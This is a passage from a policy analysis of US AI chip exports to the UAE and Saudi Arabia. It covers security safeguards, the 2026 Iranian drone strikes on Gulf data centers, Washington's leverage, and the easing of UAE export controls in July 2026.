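The proposed cybersecurity standard looks rather low for this threat. The US government considers it good enough for unclassified data, but a host government's intelligence service could pressure local staff or send its own people into the building. The safest course is to keep the newest model weights out of the region, which fits the authors' demand that American companies keep their most advanced operations elsewhere. Meanwhile, Washington's November 2026 rule formally removed one legal tool, the export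 category for model weights that the AI diffusion rule had created.

### What the host government might do

The Foreign Policy essay warns that AI could greatly strengthen the Gulf states' surveillance and cyber capabilities, and says both governments have "a disturbing habit of spying on U.S. citizens." The five safeguards mostly don't address this risk, which has little to do with China. A Gulf government could buy chips legally, keep them where it said it would, give no Chinese customer access to them, and still use them to monitor dissidents.

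The inspections the authors wanted would help a little. So would American co-ownership, which they thought would make spying on Americans less likely. Both would help more with data centers that sell to the public than with a cluster owned by a security agency.

In a more dramatic scenario, the government would seize the chips by sending in troops or ordering local staff to stop taking instructions from America. The 2024 paper attributes this argument to Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who favor control, who think a government might do this if it believed a major AI breakthrough was imminent. The paper cites Iran's nationalization of British oil interests in the 1950s and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 as parallels. Aschenbrenner asked whether Americans really wanted such infrastructure "controlled by some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship." Neither the Foreign Policy essay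 nor the checklist repeats the Suez comparison.

Seizing a data center would be worth much less to a government than seizing a canal. Egypt could keep collecting tolls from the Suez Canal for decades, but AI chips need replacing within a few years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems also need frequent updates, so a model running on local servers falls behind if the provider cuts off access. A government that seized a cluster would infuriate the United States and get some months of first-rate computing power before the cluster lost value.

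That would be a terrible trade unless those months were decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks they could be. American operators don't offer much protection in this case, because the host government controls the police and the power supply.

### The warning about drones

Winter-Levy turned to the risk of military attack in July 2025, two months after the deals and seven months before the war with Iran. He and Christopher Chivvis, a Carnegie colleague, published an opinion article in The Washington Post titled *The gulf is not the place to build the world's AI infrastructure*. Summarizing it on Bluesky on July 23, Winter-Levy wrote that Trump's plan would put an important part of the world's AI infrastructure in places "highly vulnerable to drone attack," and that physical security had barely come up in the public debate.

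The region already had a precedent. Marks recalls in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that a 2019 drone and cruise missile attack cut Saudi oil output by 5.7 million barrels a day in a single morning.

The US government still focused on China. In January 2026, the UAE and Qatar joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on semiconductor supply chains and export controls. Scroll points out that the initiative contained nothing about defending data centers from attack.

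### The March 2026 strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at targets across the Gulf. In the first days of the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE. A nearby drone strike damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, according to The Week.

All three went offline. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. EnterpriseAM, a news service whose own website went down, reported that Amazon's UAE data center was still offline two and a half months later.

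Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because such centers supported enemy military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence tasks. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian statement, and Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes had disrupted any military work.

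In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened Stargate UAE. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the threat was credible because the Guard had already struck commercial data centers.

Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that an attacker can take a whole data center offline by knocking out some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the servers. He called the strikes "a harbinger of what's to come" and expected similar attacks outside the Middle East. In June, he and his co-authors argued that the United States had just spent heavily to bring chip manufacturing home from one geopolitical hotspot and shouldn't move its next critical technology to another.

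His prediction that attacks will spread makes it harder to choose alternatives to the Gulf, because some of them also have hostile, well-armed neighbors. Finland, one of the most promising members of the coalition he and his co-authors propose, has a long border with Russia, and South Korea is within range of North Korean missiles. Both are probably safer than the Gulf for now, partly because they have stronger alliances.

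### Are air defenses good enough?

Mohammed Soliman, who had urged Washington to build in the Gulf, thought the strikes changed very little. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors and failed. The Gulf still has long-term state investment, cheap energy and proximity to large markets. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. He repeated the argument in July in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions*, a response to calls to move AI work elsewhere.

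He also thinks that defending data centers is feasible, and gives these figures for the war up to May 6:

| | Launched | Hit something | Share that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 2,201 | 150 | 7% |
| Drones | 5,208 | 253 | 5% |

Marks also thinks the air defenses performed well. He considers data centers no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the oil refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have defended for years. He thinks the real problem is that governments may still treat data centers as commercial property outside the area they protect.

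These interception rates are impressive, but they still leave about 400 hits, and only a few hits shut down the Amazon sites. The average is also a poor guide to the outcome of a determined attack on one place. If each drone had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attack with 50 drones would have about a 92 percent chance of landing at least one. One drone wouldn't destroy a campus as large as the one in Abu Dhabi, but it could shut down part of it for months if it hit the cooling or power equipment.

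A Carnegie Endowment analysis of the war (2026) is also less positive about the defenses. It gives lower totals for Iranian launches but finds that the drones became more accurate over time, probably with Russian help. Iran damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment, more than officials had acknowledged. One was a $540 million American radar plane parked at a Saudi air base, which was presumably better defended than an Amazon data center.

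Soliman accepts that the current defenses were not designed to protect giant AI clusters. He says governments could put dedicated air defenses around the data centers or rely on a stronger national system that also covers cities and power plants. He expects the national system to cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few sites.

Soliman does seem right that the Gulf states won't give up. G42 said its "conviction has only deepened," according to The Next Web, although a CSIS expert quoted in the same article expected future data centers there to be slower and more expensive to build. Soliman also reports that some American tech companies are waiting to see how the war ends. But the Gulf states' determination doesn't answer Winter-Levy's objection, because he doubted that the United States should depend on data centers there.

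Protecting chips from China can also make them harder to protect from Iran. Responsible Statecraft argues that the American conditions, including the removal of Huawei and strict security protocols, tied the Gulf more closely to US strategy and so made its data centers targets. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Iran also hit a luxury resort in Dubai. Still, running American military software under American supervision makes a data center a more attractive target.

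Backups may be more useful than interceptors for some kinds of work. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, wants the region's governments to agree to let one another use their infrastructure after an attack. Marks suggests contracts that let critical systems move to allied countries within minutes. That could keep a bank's app or a finished AI model running, but it wouldn't do much for a large training run, because few places have a spare cluster of that size.

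Spreading the chips across many sites, as the UAE now plans to do for the later parts of its campus, limits what one attack can destroy but would give American officials more buildings to inspect.

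## What could Washington demand in return, and what did it get?

The safeguards proposed in May 2025 depended on the Gulf states accepting them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington could insist on them because its leverage was "likely the greatest the country will have for years to come." Fourteen months later, the Commerce Department exempted the UAE's government and G42 from chip licensing. By then Washington had obtained some monitoring and large promises of investment, but no public commitment to stop funding Chinese AI.

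### Why the Gulf needed American chips

The Gulf states had nowhere else to buy chips on this scale. Just Security's 2025 article cites public estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips in 2024. For 2025, the estimates were 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 of the newer 910Cs. The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year was larger than the 2025 total, and Nvidia's latest chips were also better than Huawei's.

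SMIC might have made more than this, for instance by switching production from phone processors, but according to the article it would probably still have fallen short of demand within China. In May 2025, Malaysia announced plans for the first deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, involving just 3,000 chips.

These estimates are old, and Chinese production may well have grown since. But in late 2026, G42 was considering selling control of itself to keep its supply of American chips, and in November Washington still thought it worth restricting Chinese remote access to them. Neither would make much sense if Huawei could offer comparable chips in large numbers. This is only indirect evidence, since customers might also prefer Nvidia for its speed or software.

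China could weaken the American position without matching Nvidia. In Winter-Levy's 2024 paper, supporters of diffusion argue that China could compete in running AI models sooner than in training them. Beijing might also try to lock users in with small Huawei clusters that run Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

### Who has leverage after the chips arrive?

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered the threat of refusing future licenses to be Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips last three to five years. A company that broke its promises in 2027 could keep running its existing chips, but by the early 2030s it would struggle to replace them. They opposed any deal that didn't give Washington reliable information and a continuing power to cut off supply, though they acknowledged that foreign governments would try to avoid such terms.

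The Gulf states also gain leverage once the deals are running. According to Just Security, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. If American companies operate most of the chips in Abu Dhabi, cutting off the UAE would hurt them too, and they would probably lobby against it. China also has some influence, because much of the money the Gulf states promised to invest in the United States comes from oil sales to China.

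### What the authors wanted to ask for

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors for two reasons. Billions of dollars from sovereign wealth funds could greatly speed up China's progress. US investors also faced limits on financing these sectors, so a Gulf fund without such limits would have an unfair advantage over them.

Lawfare reports that in 2024 the venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for Zhipu, a Chinese AI startup. It adds that the Chinese investments G42 gave up that year went to a new vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also controls. A useful commitment would therefore have to cover state funds as well as G42.

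Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also listed concessions that had less to do with AI:

- An end to joint military exercises with China, which both countries had held in the previous two years
- Verifiable cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE
- Limits on Huawei equipment in Gulf 5G networks
- Support for US positions at the UN, where most Gulf states had abstained on many US-backed votes
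- Limits on support for armed proxies that threaten regional stability
- Better access for the US military, help against international crime, and lower trade barriers

They offered these as examples and noted that linking many issues in one negotiation has drawbacks. Asking for all of them at once would probably have failed.

The Lawfare article is more optimistic about what the deals could achieve, but it calls for the same limits on investment in China. It also calls for Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud providers in strategic areas. The UAE's TAMM platform for government services, for example, relied on Tencent's cloud.

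The Lawfare article's more distinctive idea is to use Gulf money to spread American technology. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could pay for data centers that US cloud companies run in poorer countries, as G42 and Microsoft planned to do in Kenya. Beijing spends more public money than Washington on AI infrastructure abroad, so Gulf funding would fill a gap. This is a good argument for a deal, but not for one without conditions, and the article warns against giving away leverage without meaningful returns.

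### Investment pledges and other risks

The Trump administration gave heavy weight to investment pledges, though Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that trading large quantities of chips for "illusory investment commitments" would be a mistake.

TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and that its trade minister claimed in July 2026 that it was ahead of schedule. Even if he is right, it's hard to tell how much of this investment was in return for chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the July 2026 rule, values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. An investor that large would presumably have invested some of the new money anyway.

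Besides misjudged leverage, Winter-Levy had warned in 2024 that Washington might negotiate for so long that American companies lost ground abroad, and that it could cause offense. One industry source told him that separate chip allowances for each country would become a "trustometer," showing everyone how much the United States trusted each government. Winter-Levy also predicted that Trump might not bargain especially hard with the Gulf, given his personal relationships with its leaders.

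### The approvals of 2025

Months after Trump's visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had yet to issue any licenses under the new framework, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. His department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. So the administration used its leverage, at least partly to get the kind of concession that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy trusted least.

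Microsoft received the first licenses in September 2025 and announced them in November. The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE* reports that they covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and that the chips supplied included GB300s. The Associated Press (2025) figure of more than 60,000 Nvidia chips is therefore misleading. An A100 has slightly less than a third of an H100's processing speed, so the licenses allowed about 19,000 H100-equivalents, which would be fewer than 10,000 GB300s.

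In early October, the department also reportedly licensed Nvidia to supply US customers in the UAE, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. Gulf companies had to wait until November 19, when the U.S. Commerce Department, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The wording is slightly unclear about whether they had to share this amount, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that each company could buy that many.

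Each company was allowed about 35,000 chips, roughly a third of the 100,000 a year that G42 had sought and 6 percent of the 600,000 that Humain said it planned to buy. At 2.5 H100s per chip, each allowance was equivalent to about 87,500 H100s, far below the 400,000 that had worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements." The department didn't publish these with the announcement and said it was still talking with the companies about them. Soliman supports the deals but, like their critics, wanted more openness. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, he urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to expect before investing.

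In February 2026, G42 made a more concrete concession. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that the company had agreed to build a monitoring system for its clusters in the UAE. American policymakers could use it to check whether anyone was accessing the chips in breach of export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented." It comes fairly close to the verification Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had asked for, although its value depends on how much it lets American policymakers see.

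### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Commerce Department published its new rule on July 14, 2026, four days after it took effect. It moved the UAE into a favored group of countries and made it easier to export military items, satellites and other sensitive goods there. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) objected to press reports that the rule had removed licensing requirements. Advanced AI chips going to the UAE still need a license unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The original list has three parts:

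- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

The rule does not limit how many chips these buyers can get or impose new security conditions on their purchases, although general restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

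Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Unlike in ordinary licensing, the Departments of Defense and Energy have no stated role. The Commerce Department also plans to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the administration's reasons for the change: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for the US military operation against Iran and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that the chief executive of Core42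 said the change would strengthen AI security.

Washington did get military cooperation, which was on Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's longer list of possible concessions. But the UAE had already given this help. Rewarding it may encourage more without committing the UAE to anything on China.

### Winter-Levy's criticism of the rule

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought the administration had given away far too much. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, they wrote that G42 could now buy millions of chips and build some of the world's biggest data centers without the security conditions on earlier shipments. They said Washington would see less of what happened there and have less legal authority over it, while the UAE would gain influence over American AI policy.

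They saw no new Emirati security commitments and "no visible concessions" on China or Russia. The main thing the United States might get was a reported promise that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors, which would improve oversight. They also expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to seek similar treatment, and each new exemption would leave Washington with less to bargain with.

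Their account makes the rule sound somewhat broader than it is. They don't mention that G42's exemption expires in April 2027, or that the company had agreed to monitoring in February. Emirati companies not on the list still need licenses, and Washington's November rule has since restored some limits on Chinese remote use. But they are right that the published terms require very little in exchange for unlimited purchases.

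The article also mentions the Trump family's financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats, says a company associated with him bought 49 percent of the family's cryptocurrency firm four days before Trump's inauguration. It lists ten later government decisions that favored the UAE, including the chip approvals, and raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected that suggestion, saying the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. The timing is a fair reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the investment caused the decisions.

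### Which of the proposed terms did Washington get?

Some concessions may be in agreements that neither side has published, so the table separates terms that Washington apparently didn't get from those on which there is no public information.

| Proposed term | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips | G42's Chinese holdings moved to another vehicle under the same control | Apparently not obtained from the UAE; not disclosed for Saudi Arabia |
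| Security rules and regular reports | Conditions on the November 2025 approvals | Obtained for those chips; details not disclosed |
| Verification of how buyers use chips | G42's monitoring system | Partly obtained from the UAE; not disclosed for Saudi Arabia |
| Strong export control laws | The Commerce Department praises the UAE's system | At least partly in place in the UAE |
| End to military ties with China | None in the November 2025 statement or the July 2026 rule | Not disclosed |
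| Limits on Huawei in 5G networks | Huawei still has a role in a Saudi network | Not obtained from Saudi Arabia; not disclosed for the UAE |
| Support in UN votes | None in the November 2025 statement or the July 2026 rule | Not disclosed |
| Limits on support for armed proxies | Members of Congress cited evidence in May 2025 that the UAE was arming a Sudanese militia | Not obtained by then |
| American ownership of large buyers | G42's deadline of April 2027 | Undecided |

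### What leverage remains?

The United States still has considerable leverage over G42. Unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise, the company's exemption ends on April 6, 2027. If G42 hasn't become an American company by then, it has to apply to stay on the list. TNW cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to form a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment.

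A sale would go further than the joint ventures that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had suggested for large buyers. Washington would also lose much of its remaining leverage, because G42 could then keep its exemption without applying again. If G42 doesn't sell, the UAE government's own exemption, which has no expiry date, offers a partial alternative. A ministry could keep buying chips for itself, but it couldn't buy them license-free for a company that had dropped off the list.

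Washington has more direct leverage over Saudi Arabia, because Humain did not get an exemption in July. Congress may tighten the rules for everyone. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that lawmakers were pushing in November 2026 to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense bill.

### How many chips have arrived?

Far fewer chips have arrived than the May 2025 announcements suggested. Before the July 2026 rule, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size, according to Just Security. In December 2025, Humain received at least some Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300.

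G42's chief executive said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would power the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that this phase was still expected to start operating in 2026. Another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips in August, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*. Aleria's expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of the chips may not be in the Gulf.

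In Saudi Arabia, Humain's October 2026 plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips. The first phase was due to start by the end of the year, but large-scale deployment won't begin until mid-2027.

Nvidia said in October that the war had not changed its plans for the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). A month later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Winter-Levy told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts but focus more on compliance and on checking how customers use its chips. He also expected "fewer splashy announcements of new deals."
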